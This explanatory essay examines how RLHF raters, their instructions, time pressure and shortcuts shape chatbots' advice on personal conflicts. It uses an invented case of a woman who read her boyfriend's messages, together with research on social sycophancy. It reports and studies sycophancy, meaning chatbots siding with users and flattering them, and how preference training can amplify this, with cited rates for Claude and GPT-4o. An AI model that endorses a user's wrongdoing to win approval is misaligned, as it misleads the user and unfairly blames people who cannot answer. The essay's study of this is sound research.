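# How rater pools and annotation instructions shape the personal advice AI models give

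## How a rater's choice becomes a chatbot's advice

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get part of their manner from people's judgements about which of two replies is better. Developers collect many such judgements and adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the preferred kind of reply. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who compare the replies, called raters, include paid workers, study participants, and ordinary users who click on the answer they like. Raters will mostly agree on arithmetic questions, but when the question is about a marriage or a quarrel between friends, their choice can depend on who they are, what their written instructions say, how long they have, and how much they like being agreed with.

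Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her boyfriend had been distant for weeks, and that she read his text messages while he slept and found nothing. He has found out and is furious, and she asks whether his anger is unfair. A rater reads two replies and picks one. Reply A says that she must have been anxious, that anyone in her place would have looked, and that he is overreacting to a problem he caused. Reply B says that weeks of distance would worry anybody, but that reading a partner's messages in secret is a breach of trust and he has reason to be angry. It suggests that she could apologise for that first and bring up the distance afterwards.

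### Validation and endorsement

Both replies offer emotional validation, which means telling the user that her feelings are understandable. Only A adds endorsement, by taking her side on what happened and who is to blame. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines emotional validation as language that "reassures the user and provides empathy without critique", and moral endorsement as affirming that the user is right instead of identifying any wrongdoing. B's opening sympathy would not count as validation under the paper's definition, because criticism follows it. The broader definition used here is more useful for studying advice, because it includes replies that sympathize with the user's feelings but criticize what the user did.

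*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the later, published version of that work, defines social sycophancy as the excessive preservation of a user's face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A chatbot can protect a user's face by affirming her or by avoiding any challenge to her. Reply A validates her feelings and accepts her framing, which treats his anger as the issue rather than the fact that she read his messages. A vaguer reply, such as that every couple handles privacy differently, would protect her face through indirectness. The fourth form in *ELEPHANT*, moral sycophancy, is taking whichever side the user happens to be on. One reply isn't enough to establish it, because we would also need to know what the chatbot would have told the boyfriend.

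Much depends on what counts as "excessive". Cheng and colleagues note that validation comforts some people and misleads others, and they leave open what an ideal reply would be. Specialists also disagree, more about how a model handles users' feelings than about whether it adopts their positions. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Shifting to match a user's stance on an interpersonal conflict scored 1.34 on average. Subtler behaviours towards the user as a person, such as using a deferential tone or omitting feedback that might hurt, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. Individual experts also agreed poorly with one another. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect.

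Ye and colleagues add that validating the feelings of someone in distress may be expected and beneficial. They quote a mental health passage that OpenAI added in October 2025 to its Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave. According to the passage, the assistant should affirm a user's emotional experience without affirming ungrounded beliefs that could lead to distress. Reply B treats blame in a similar way.

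### From comparisons to a score

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a kind of training that has three steps and starts from a model that already predicts text well. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate a set of good example replies. The model can then answer the woman's message, and on different tries it may produce something like A or B.

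In the second step, the model generates pairs of replies to many messages, and raters mark the better reply in each pair. The resulting preference data records the message, the winning reply and the losing reply, but usually not the rater's reasons. If the message is about an argument with a boyfriend, a rater who chooses a reply for its warm tone leaves the same record as one who chooses it because they think the boyfriend is in the wrong.

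Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives every reply a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The left side is the probability that a rater drawn at random from the pool picks A over B. On the right, r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies to this message. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward would leave the probability the same. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

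Suppose 70% of the raters in a pool lean towards agreement and pick A with probability 0.7, while the other 30% pick it with probability 0.4. A then receives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61 of all judgements. To reproduce that share, the two rewards must differ by the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.61/0.39), or about 0.45. The reward model cannot record that the 61% came from two groups of raters with different preferences.

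Raters do disagree about this often. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two 2022 projects, even with trained labellers, though neither figure is about relationship advice. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert lists what developers combine in the one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, but also the rater's psychology and culture and the interface the rater used.

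According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the standard approach assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicting choices are noisy readings of one truth. Many developers go further by having several people rate each pair of responses and keeping only the majority's verdict, so the choices of the 39% in the minority can be discarded before the reward model is trained.

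Halpern and colleagues also present a proof that, with unlimited data and a reward model free to give any score, the fitted rewards rank replies by their Borda count. This measure from voting theory is the average share of raters who prefer a reply to a randomly drawn alternative, and it favours broadly acceptable replies. A blunt reply that half the pool admires and half resents can score below one that nobody minds much. Replies like B, which give the user unwelcome news, seem more likely than soothing ones to divide a pool in this way.

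### From a score to behaviour

The third step is preference training, in which developers adjust the chatbot towards replies with high reward. The reward model is an imperfect guide, and a chatbot that chased its scores without limit could end up with odd replies that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

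KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities for its replies have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the price of moving. The best solution has an exact form:

new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β)

Here r is the reply's reward, and ∝ means that a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some papers, including Halpern and colleagues', use β for the inverse of this quantity, so a large β means strong pressure. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, using a method based on the same solution.

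Preference training multiplies the chatbot's starting odds of giving the woman reply A rather than reply B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With β = 1, the factor is 0.61/0.39, or 1.56. If A and B start out equally likely, the trained chatbot gives A 61% of the time, matching the split in the rater pool. With β = 0.1, the factor is (0.61/0.39)^10, or about 88, and the chatbot gives A about 99% of the time.

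The second chatbot favours A more strongly than anyone in the invented pool. Even the raters who lean towards agreement chose A only seven times in ten. The other 30% of raters chose B six times in ten, but a user now gets B once in a hundred times. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse". They calculate that with β = 0.1, a reply that more than 70% of raters prefer will appear more than 99% of the time. With no penalty, the model gives the majority's reply every time, even if raters split 51 to 49.

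The starting model matters as well. If supervised fine-tuning had left the chatbot giving A in one case out of ten, training with β = 1 would raise that to 15%, and training with β = 0.1 to 91%. A reply that the starting model never gives stays at zero whatever its reward. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, the starting model often put almost all the probability on one of the two, so raters have less influence than the even start in the example suggests. Real training also uses finite data and often stops before it reaches the optimum, so a real chatbot may end up well short of the idealised 99 to 1 split.

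Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when this process makes a model agree with its users more. Under mild training pressure, agreement grows if agreeing replies earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. That gap can only come from comparisons like A against B, where one reply agrees and the other corrects. A few pairs in which raters overwhelmingly reject the agreeing reply can outweigh many in which they mildly favour it, so counting wins is not enough to predict the gap.

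They tested the idea on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, a simple stand-in for preference training. Choosing among more candidates increased agreement on the questions where agreeing replies scored higher and reduced it on those where correcting replies did.

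This is good evidence that behaviour follows the reward. It also means that true answers earned more reward on most of these questions, whereas the question about the boyfriend's anger has no such true answer. Cheng and colleagues did find that preference datasets reward social sycophancy in advice, but this does not show how much of a finished chatbot's behaviour comes from preference training rather than earlier stages.

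### Four ways to move the numbers

In the invented example, the rater pool determines the 70/30 mix. The annotation instructions, which are the written guidance on what makes one reply better than another, can change the question every rater answers, for instance from which reply is more pleasant to which would help the woman more a month later. The time available limits how much of each reply a rater reads and considers. Raters' own taste for agreement helps explain why the larger group picks A seven times in ten rather than five.

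The table changes one thing at a time. All its numbers are illustrative, and A and B start out equally likely.

| Change to the invented pool | Share of judgements for A | Reward gap | Chatbot gives A when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0.45 | 99% |
| Pool: the 70/30 mix reverses | 49% | −0.04 | 40% |
| Instructions: every rater's probability of picking A falls by 0.1 | 51% | 0.04 | 60% |
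| Time: half of all judgements become coin tosses | 55.5% | 0.22 | 90% |
| Taste: the larger group picks A with probability 0.8 | 68% | 0.75 | over 99.9% |

Under strong training pressure, a difference of ten or twelve percentage points in the pooled share is enough to turn a nearly balanced chatbot into one that nearly always endorses the user. If haste only makes raters guess more often, it narrows the gap between the answers without changing which one they favor overall. If it makes them rely on an easy cue, such as a sympathetic first sentence, it has the same kind of effect as a change in their preferences.

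Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters may prefer replies that agree with the user. A rater may favour a reply that feels supportive or saves the user's face, even without sharing the user's belief. A rater may also share that belief. For example, someone who once read a partner's phone and felt justified may think A is correct. If shared belief is an important reason, the preference should be strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, because the user and the rater then have the same view of the quarrel. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

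### Why personal advice is exposed

A rater who compares two answers about a country's capital can look up the capital and choose the correct answer, regardless of which one they like better. Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and one example in the lecture is which tone is kinder. Whether the boyfriend's anger is fair may depend on what the couple had agreed about privacy, or on whether he had lied to her before, and her message mentions neither.

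Even a full message may not show what another person meant. *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a study of how chatbots handle ambiguous social situations, notes that the meaning of someone's behaviour is often undetermined when a user asks for an interpretation. The study compared 72 replies from GPT, Claude and Gemini models, which overwhelmingly settled the ambiguity instead of preserving it. Different models gave confident but contradictory readings of the same situation. A rater comparing two such readings has no basis for marking either as wrong, and may well choose by how they sound.

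The boyfriend cannot correct the story or vote on the replies. *ASIDE* (2026), a paper on conflict between intimate partners, describes how each partner knows their own experience firsthand but must infer the other's from incomplete evidence. Stepping back from one's own feelings can calm a person down, but it "cannot supply the partner's missing account". The paper cites a series of 25 experiments in which people understood someone better after getting that person's perspective directly, but not after being told to imagine it. Raters can only imagine the boyfriend's perspective, so more time and clearer instructions might make them more careful but would not give them his side of the story.

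Raters and the chatbot both have only the user's account, with the user's wording and emphasis. *What Did They Mean?* found that models aligned with the narrator more often when the account was in the first person. Cheng and colleagues measured the same weakness with 1,591 conflicts from AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases where the forum had sided with the poster. They had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's position, then asked 11 models for a verdict on both versions. On average, the models cleared both tellers in 48% of the pairs, which means the verdict in those pairs depended on who was telling the story.

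Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found a related pattern in about 38,000 real guidance conversations. Ye and colleagues summarise the analysis, in which Claude's replies were sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. Users also pushed back more often on relationship guidance, in 21% of conversations against an average of 15% in other areas, and sycophancy was twice as common in conversations with pushback as in those without. Anthropic attributes this partly to Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic, and partly to Claude hearing only one side of the story. The figures describe finished chatbots, so they cannot separate raters' influence from what the model had already learned from example replies and ordinary text.

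## Who the raters are and what they are told

AI companies publish little about the people who rate replies or the guidance they receive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose culture and values such training reflects, reports that OpenAI gave some information about the early stages of its feedback collection but has disclosed few details since. The fullest accounts are two 2022 research papers, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, about systems that are now obsolete. Open datasets, a public voting site and leaked contractor guides provide some information about later practice.

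### How companies chose their raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI to train InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes a four-part screening test. The researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which messages and replies contained sensitive content, and about how replies ranked by quality. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The rough thresholds were 75% agreement and a writing score of 6.

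This test selected people who already largely agreed with the researchers. Sensitive content meant anything that could cause strong negative feelings, and the paper's examples included judgemental text as well as toxic and violent text. A candidate who saw nothing wrong with a scolding reply could therefore have lost marks. Whether reply B scolds the woman who read her boyfriend's messages is partly a matter of taste, and candidates were judged against the researchers' taste.

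Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. About three quarters of them were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. The published results also cover gender and ethnicity, but not religion or marital status. Either of these might affect how much privacy a person thinks partners owe each other.

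For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), Anthropic first recruited American workers with the "Masters" qualification on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations and kept the people whose writing was sophisticated and varied, expecting good writers to be good judges too. They later added freelancers from Upwork, which brought the regular group to around 30.

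Anthropic did not select workers for agreement, and when it checked afterwards, their choices matched those of its own researchers only about 63% of the time. The 37% disagreement rate that Xiao and colleagues cite appears to come from this comparison, so it would measure disagreement between researchers and workers, not among the workers. Of the 28 regular workers who answered a survey, 68% were white, 89% were heterosexual and 89% were under 45, and none was over 54.

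With so few people, one person's opinions can change which reply the chatbot favours. If 20 workers supply 80% of the judgements, each supplies 4% on average. Suppose 51% of a pool's judgements go to reply A, and one of these workers starts picking A 40% of the time instead of 70%. A's share falls to 49.8%. Under the strong training pressure of the earlier example (β = 0.1), the chatbot's chance of giving A drops from 60% to 48%.

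Neither paper describes any test of whether raters knew something about couples or counselling. Pools have since become much larger. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors, several of whom lost the work because they used AI to do it. ChatGPT's users can also give feedback, and by January 2024 they lived in 193 countries.

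### Asker and observer

A rater can judge replies as the asker or as an observer. An asker treats the message as their own and picks the reply they would rather get. An observer reads somebody else's message and decides which reply is better for that person. The role makes little difference for a question about train times. It matters more in the quarrel over the text messages, where a rater in the asker role has just admitted to something and chooses between a reply that absolves them and one that criticizes them.

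Bai and colleagues had each worker act as the asker, writing a message on any topic, choosing between two replies and continuing the conversation from the chosen one. They instructed workers to consider whether a reply was a reasonable attempt to "directly help me". Each choice influenced which replies the worker compared next. A worker who picked A would probably go on to discuss the boyfriend's overreaction, while one who picked B might ask how to word an apology.

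A paid worker who mentions a boyfriend may have invented him. Someone who makes up a quarrel to complete a task has less self-image to protect than someone in a real one, so these workers were probably less defensive than real users are.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena are closer to real users. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, launched the public website in May 2023, and anyone can use it to compare chatbots for free. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among its voters, explains the procedure. A visitor types a message, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming them. The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like before voting for one of the two answers, calling it a draw or rejecting both. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote.

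Arena has no rubric, and it doesn't screen voters or tell them what "better" means. The voters also change from month to month. The site had collected more than 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). It ranks models from these votes using methods that include the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also used to turn raters' choices into rewards. If the woman brought her question to Arena, she could vote for whichever answer made her feel better, and her vote would count as much as one about a programming error.

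*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the crowd's votes agree well with those of expert raters across the whole mixture of questions that visitors ask. This suggests that the crowd is generally competent, but the two groups could still disagree about who is at fault in a quarrel.

OpenAI's contract labelers for InstructGPT mostly judged replies to messages that customers had typed into OpenAI's test page, ranking between four and nine replies to each message. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler who sees only the message may misread what the customer wanted. In their guide for the final evaluations, however, they told labelers to decide borderline cases by asking themselves which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

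If Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture about shared belief is right, raters in the asker role should lean further towards A than observers do.

### What the published guides favour

Bai and colleagues deliberately kept their definition of helpfulness loose and largely let workers follow their own intuitions. They hoped that data from a varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller, heavily checked dataset. They did give some direction in a longer guide. In its one sentence on personal matters, they wrote that if a worker tells the AI about "a difficult personal situation", helping might involve showing empathy and understanding. They also asked for an assistant that is polite and friendly, helps as a friend or subject expert would, and never condones obviously bad behaviour.

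These instructions don't settle the choice between the two replies. Both show empathy. A close friend might well write A, and a couples counsellor would more likely write something like B. Under the guide, a worker has to reject A if they consider it obviously bad to read a partner's messages in secret, but can pick A if they consider it a small lapse. Anthropic also told its regular workers in a message that it wanted the model to contradict them when they wrote nonsense, but the example was a question about putting machine screws in pasta.

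OpenAI's guide was more detailed. Ouyang and colleagues print an excerpt from the version used in the final evaluations, where labelers judged whether replies were helpful, truthful and harmless. The guide says a helpful reply follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. The table shows how some of the guide's rules apply to the quarrel.

| Rule in OpenAI's 2022 guide | Effect on the choice between A and B |
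|---|---|
| Answer the question the user meant to ask | Favours A if the rater thinks she wants comfort, B if the rater thinks she wants a straight answer |
| Correct a false premise instead of going along with it | Favours B, if the rater thinks his anger is justified |
| Avoid psychological and social harm to people | Favours A if the rater has her present distress in mind, B if the rater also thinks of the boyfriend |
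| Do not give bad real-world advice | Slightly favours A, which contains no advice that could go wrong |
| In borderline cases, pick the reply you would rather receive | Favours A among raters who dislike criticism |

The order of priority probably mattered more than any single rule. In the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness came before helpfulness for most tasks. A much more helpful reply could still be rated higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as therapy, loan applications, and medical or legal advice. The guide didn't mention relationships, so a rater would have had to decide whether a quarrel between partners was close enough to therapy to count as high-stakes.

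For the training data, OpenAI had told the same contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the order of priorities used in evaluation reflected what they cared about, but that using it in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to later work. A rater who took helpfulness to mean giving the woman the support she wanted would have had more reason to choose A in training than in the final test. Few of the messages were of this kind. In one test set, 3.9% of messages asked for advice on any subject, and 0.8% asked for a moral judgement.

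Both companies also discarded close comparisons. OpenAI's contractors could rank two replies as tied, and the researchers dropped the ties before training the reward model. Anthropic's workers indicated how strongly they preferred a reply, and the researchers discarded every comparison at the weakest level. This filtering can reverse a majority. Suppose that out of 100 raters, 45 clearly prefer A, 25 clearly prefer B and 30 slightly prefer B. B wins by 55 to 45 if every judgement counts, but A wins by 45 to 25 without the weak preferences. The filtering may therefore favour comforting replies, since it seems plausible that people feel more strongly about them than about replies they accept with some reluctance.

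Some open datasets define quality more strictly. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first in a series from the chip company Nvidia, about 200 annotators in the United States scored replies on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The paper prints their guidelines, which define each attribute and every level of its scale and include annotated examples. At least two people reviewed each annotation. The prompts came from tasks such as brainstorming, summarising and answering questions.

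These scales would barely distinguish A from B. Both replies are short, simple and coherent, and a rater can't look up which one is correct about the boyfriend in a reference work. The comparison would depend mostly on the helpfulness score, and the dispute is about what counts as helpful.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons for which annotators had to write down their reasons, with guidance to focus on the substance of a reply. A language model then sorted the reasons. Annotators mentioned factors close to the HelpSteer attributes in 90.1% of cases, style in 5.9%, and factors the paper classes as sycophantic, meaning that the reply resembled the prompt, in 1.4%. The paper takes these figures as a sign that the guidance worked. It may have, but people who know they should judge substance will tend to give reasons of substance. Someone who picked a reply because it was nicer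 to read could sincerely write that it answered the question more directly.

### Rules against preaching

Guidance against moralising goes back at least to InstructGPT, when OpenAI's contractors marked yes or no on a form for whether a reply "expresses moral judgment". In February 2023 OpenAI published some of its guidelines for ChatGPT. Kopytoff (2023) reported in *‘I can’t answer that’* that the chatbot was supposed to offer other people's viewpoints on touchy subjects such as racism, instead of judging one group as good or bad. A rater who applied that rule to private quarrels would dislike both A and B and prefer the vaguer reply that every couple handles privacy differently.

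In July 2025, Business Insider reported more forceful instructions, based on training documents it had obtained. Google, Meta and other technology companies were using contractors to find, flag and sometimes rewrite "preachy" replies. Freelancers for Alignerr and for Scale AI's platform Outlier had instructions to remove any hint of a lecturing or nudging tone, even from conversations about sensitive topics. In a Google project codenamed Mint, a reply counted as preachy if it urged users to change their point of view, assumed they meant harm, judged them, or promoted an opinion they had not asked for.

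On a literal reading, B breaks this rule at least twice. It judges the woman by calling what she did a breach of trust, and it urges her to see her boyfriend's anger differently. The suggestion that she apologise could count as a third violation, since she didn't ask what to do next. A passes on every point. It judges the boyfriend, saying he is overreacting to a problem he caused, but the definition only protects the user from being judged, so a chatbot that follows it can condemn anyone who isn't in the conversation.

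The companies have a reasonable motive. One sample question in the Mint guidelines was whether it is worse to be homeless or to get the wrong sandwich in an order, and a reply that began by commenting on the comparison counted as preachy. Whoever asks this is presumably joking, and lecturing them on homelessness implies that they are callous. Ouyang and colleagues also worried in 2022 that a model trained to refuse some requests would over-generalise and refuse innocuous ones. Adults who ask for help with a letter or a recipe usually haven't asked for an opinion on their morals. But the woman has asked for a moral opinion, because whether someone's anger is unfair is a moral question.

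A ban on preaching also penalises fair criticism if raters apply it to a reply's content rather than its tone. B could have made the same criticism without a verdict by telling her that he probably feels she went behind his back, and that the talk about the distance may go better once she has said sorry. A contractor who rewrites replies can make that change, which may improve the advice, but one who only chooses between two finished replies cannot. If most of the critical replies in a dataset also lecture, the reward model may learn to mark down both criticism and lecturing, because it gets no information about which of them made the replies lose.

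A strict ban on unsolicited opinions could rule out useful advice, as a sample reply in Bai and colleagues' paper shows. A user writes that their boyfriend eats but doesn't let them eat, and asks where to get food. Anthropic's trained model answers that this sounds "absolutely unacceptable", suggests going out or ordering takeout, and adds that the user should seriously consider ending the relationship if he is withholding food on purpose. The user had asked only about food, so the advice about the relationship is an unsolicited opinion under the Mint definition, but most people would surely want a chatbot to include it. The reply also takes the user's side based on one sentence, which seems right here, so endorsement isn't always a fault.

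### Project Lily

OpenAI's more recent guidance puts more weight on the opposite danger. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a programme in which OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox's outlet, 404 Media, saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and some of the users' messages. According to the documents, the programme's aims include making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from presenting itself as human.

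A contractor reads the user's message, summarises what they believe the user wants, and then rates and criticises a set of replies. The summary could decide the ratings, because B is the better answer if the contractor thinks the woman wants to know whether her boyfriend has a right to be angry, and A is better if they think she is upset after a fight and wants support. The guide asks for a reply that shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Both replies are warm, so the rating also depends on what the contractor thinks is appropriate for somebody who has just admitted to snooping.

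*你和AI的聊天记录被人看光了！官方承认 删了也没用* (2026), a summary of the affair by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives more of the criteria. Reviewers check whether a reply answers the question, and whether it sounds like a machine, talks down to the user, overuses emojis or flatters. ChatGPT may say that it found some information, but it may not claim to enjoy something "as a chef" or to know how something feels.

The last of these rules limits emotional validation. A would fail if it began "I know what that's like." It passes because saying that anyone in her place would have looked makes no claim about the chatbot's own life. Anthropic's 2022 guide likewise allowed empathy but not an assistant that mentions its pets or its son. Such rules make a chatbot more honest about itself but still let it take the user's side.

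The rule against sycophancy should favour B if the reviewer takes sycophancy to mean endorsing conduct that deserves criticism, but a reviewer who takes it to mean gushing praise will find none in A. The rule against talking down to users may lower B's score, as the ban on preaching would.

Contractors do not see usernames, but some messages come with a "user memories summary", which outlines what the person has used ChatGPT for before and can include where they live. This context could improve a rating. If the summary showed that the woman had asked about her partner's earlier affair, or had gone through his phone twice before, a reviewer might judge A and B quite differently. But the summary comes only from her conversations with the chatbot, so the boyfriend's version is still missing. Reviewers must also escalate tasks with potential safety concerns. Messages that hint at violence at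 home may therefore leave the normal queue, and the ordinary ratings may mostly concern less dangerous conflicts.

According to the Chinese report, one reviewer earned more than $50 an hour, found the work mechanical, and complained that the guides changed often and contradicted each other. This is one person's complaint, reported secondhand, so it deserves some caution. But it is plausible, because instructions to be warm but neither condescending nor flattering are hard to reconcile in a case like this one. If the guides did change, a dataset combining several months of ratings would contain answers to slightly different questions under the same label.

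Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have people read some users' chats. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Anthropic confirmed it uses human review for users who have opted in, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

### Between the guide and the chatbot

A guide is evidence of what a company wanted from its raters, but they may not follow it. In its longer guide, Anthropic told workers to be very careful not to reward false statements and warned that the assistant often made up web addresses. Yet Bai and colleagues found that workers often preferred replies with broken links, which take only a few seconds to check. If raters miss errors like these, a sentence about empathy or honesty in a personal crisis may not have much effect on them either. All 19 of the InstructGPT contractors who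 answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions were clear, but a rater can find an instruction clear and still apply it in their own way.

It is also hard to tell which ratings end up in training. Arena's votes go into a public ranking that developers cite widely. This gives developers a reason to build models that Arena's voters like, but a vote does not by itself change any model. Project Lily is meant to improve ChatGPT's replies, and its contractors' scores could be used either as training data or to test models that OpenAI has already trained. Readers can easily be misled about this, as with the InstructGPT guide, where anyone who read only the printed excerpt would get the priorities of the training data backwards.

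OpenAI's Model Spec looks like the natural link between public principles and private instructions. In OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft, the company said it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and data labelers. It had not yet done so, though it had taken parts of the text from guidance it already used for RLHF. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October version, still warns that the company's production models do not fully reflect it.

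The instructions include very little guidance specific to personal advice. Anthropic's workers had one sentence about difficult personal situations, and OpenAI's had the word "therapy" in a list of high-stakes domains. The reported rules on preaching, warmth and flattery are the same for questions about a marriage as for trivial ones. In May 2025, after withdrawing an overly flattering version of its model GPT-4o, OpenAI explained that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that "this wasn't a primary focus" at the time, and that it now had to treat such use with great care. The mental health passage that OpenAI added to the Model Spec that October covers users whose ungrounded beliefs could lead to distress. The woman's belief that her boyfriend is being unfair may be mistaken,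 but in a more ordinary way, and raters would still have to rely mostly on their own judgement.

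## Time limits, shortcuts and unstable judgements

Raters who have to rely on their own judgement need time to use it. A rater can see the warmth of reply A in its first sentence, but has to stop and think about the boyfriend to see what is wrong with it. Contractors on Project Lily have even more to do, since the guide requires them to work out what the user wants before they rate and criticise several replies. Many people who do this work say they don't have enough time.

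### Working against the clock

In September 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which organises people who work for Google's parent company, announced the results of a survey of 160 American data workers, including long interviews with 15 of them. The full report, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, found that 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task. More than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on a text as long as an essay. On some projects, workers earned nothing for a task if they exceeded its maximum time. A contractor on Google projects remembered a manager telling raters to get their times down or lose the work.

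The union and its partner, an advocacy group, found respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The sample also included content moderators and people who rate search results. The survey is good evidence that time pressure exists in this industry, but it doesn't measure how common that pressure is among people who compare chatbot replies.

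More than 60% of respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time, and a third did so every week. This could affect which conversations get rated. A long account of a failing marriage takes longer to read than a request for a recipe, so hurried raters may be skipping the messages where context matters most.

Contractors who review other people's work treat finishing very quickly as one sign of AI use. Drawing on internal documents and interviews with three contractors, Cox reports that OpenAI contractors have lost work for using AI. Two of the three said that such dismissals happen. If a rater asks a chatbot which reply is better, the dataset records the chatbot's preference as a human one, including any tendency to side with the user.

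A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. One person's ratings probably do make little difference, but four interviews are too few to show how many others do the same.

### Two ways to be wrong

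Hurried raters might guess more often, which would add random error, or they might favour replies that feel kind at first reading, which would skew the ratings towards those replies.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple formula that covers both. They wrote it for raters under psychological strain, but it works equally well for raters in a hurry:

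observed share for A = p + f × d

Here p is the share of judgements A would get if every rater had enough time, f is the fraction of judgements that raters make in a hurry, and d is how much hurrying changes the probability of picking A. If hurried raters guess, d equals 0.5 − p, which always moves the share towards 50%. If they favour kindness, d is positive even when the pool would otherwise prefer B.

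In this example, an invented pool of raters slightly prefers reply B when it has time to think, but half of all judgements are hurried. As before, the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either reply.

| What hurried raters do | Share of judgements for A | Reward of A minus reward of B | Chatbot gives A when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hurries | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| They guess | 47.5% | −0.10 | 27% |
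| They become 20 points likelier to pick A | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |

As in the earlier example, guessing only shrinks the gap between the two rewards, while a lean towards kindness shifts it, here far enough to put A ahead. Collecting more data from this pool corrects neither error and only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that independent errors average out in a large dataset if they centre on the raters' stable preference, but guesses centre on 50%.

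A shrunken gap is still easier to correct than a shifted one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) represents a rater's ability as a number that multiplies the reward gap before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability. At zero, the rater chooses at random. If haste lowers this number equally for every pair, all the gaps shrink in proportion and the ranking of replies stays the same. Developers could then compensate by lowering β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lowering β can't correct a shifted gap, because it would only make the chatbot favour the wrong reply more strongly.

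Even raters who deliberately pick the worse reply have a similar effect to raters who guess, as long as they are a minority and agree with the rest of the pool about which reply is worse. They pull each reply's share of the votes towards 50% twice as fast as the same number of people choosing at random.

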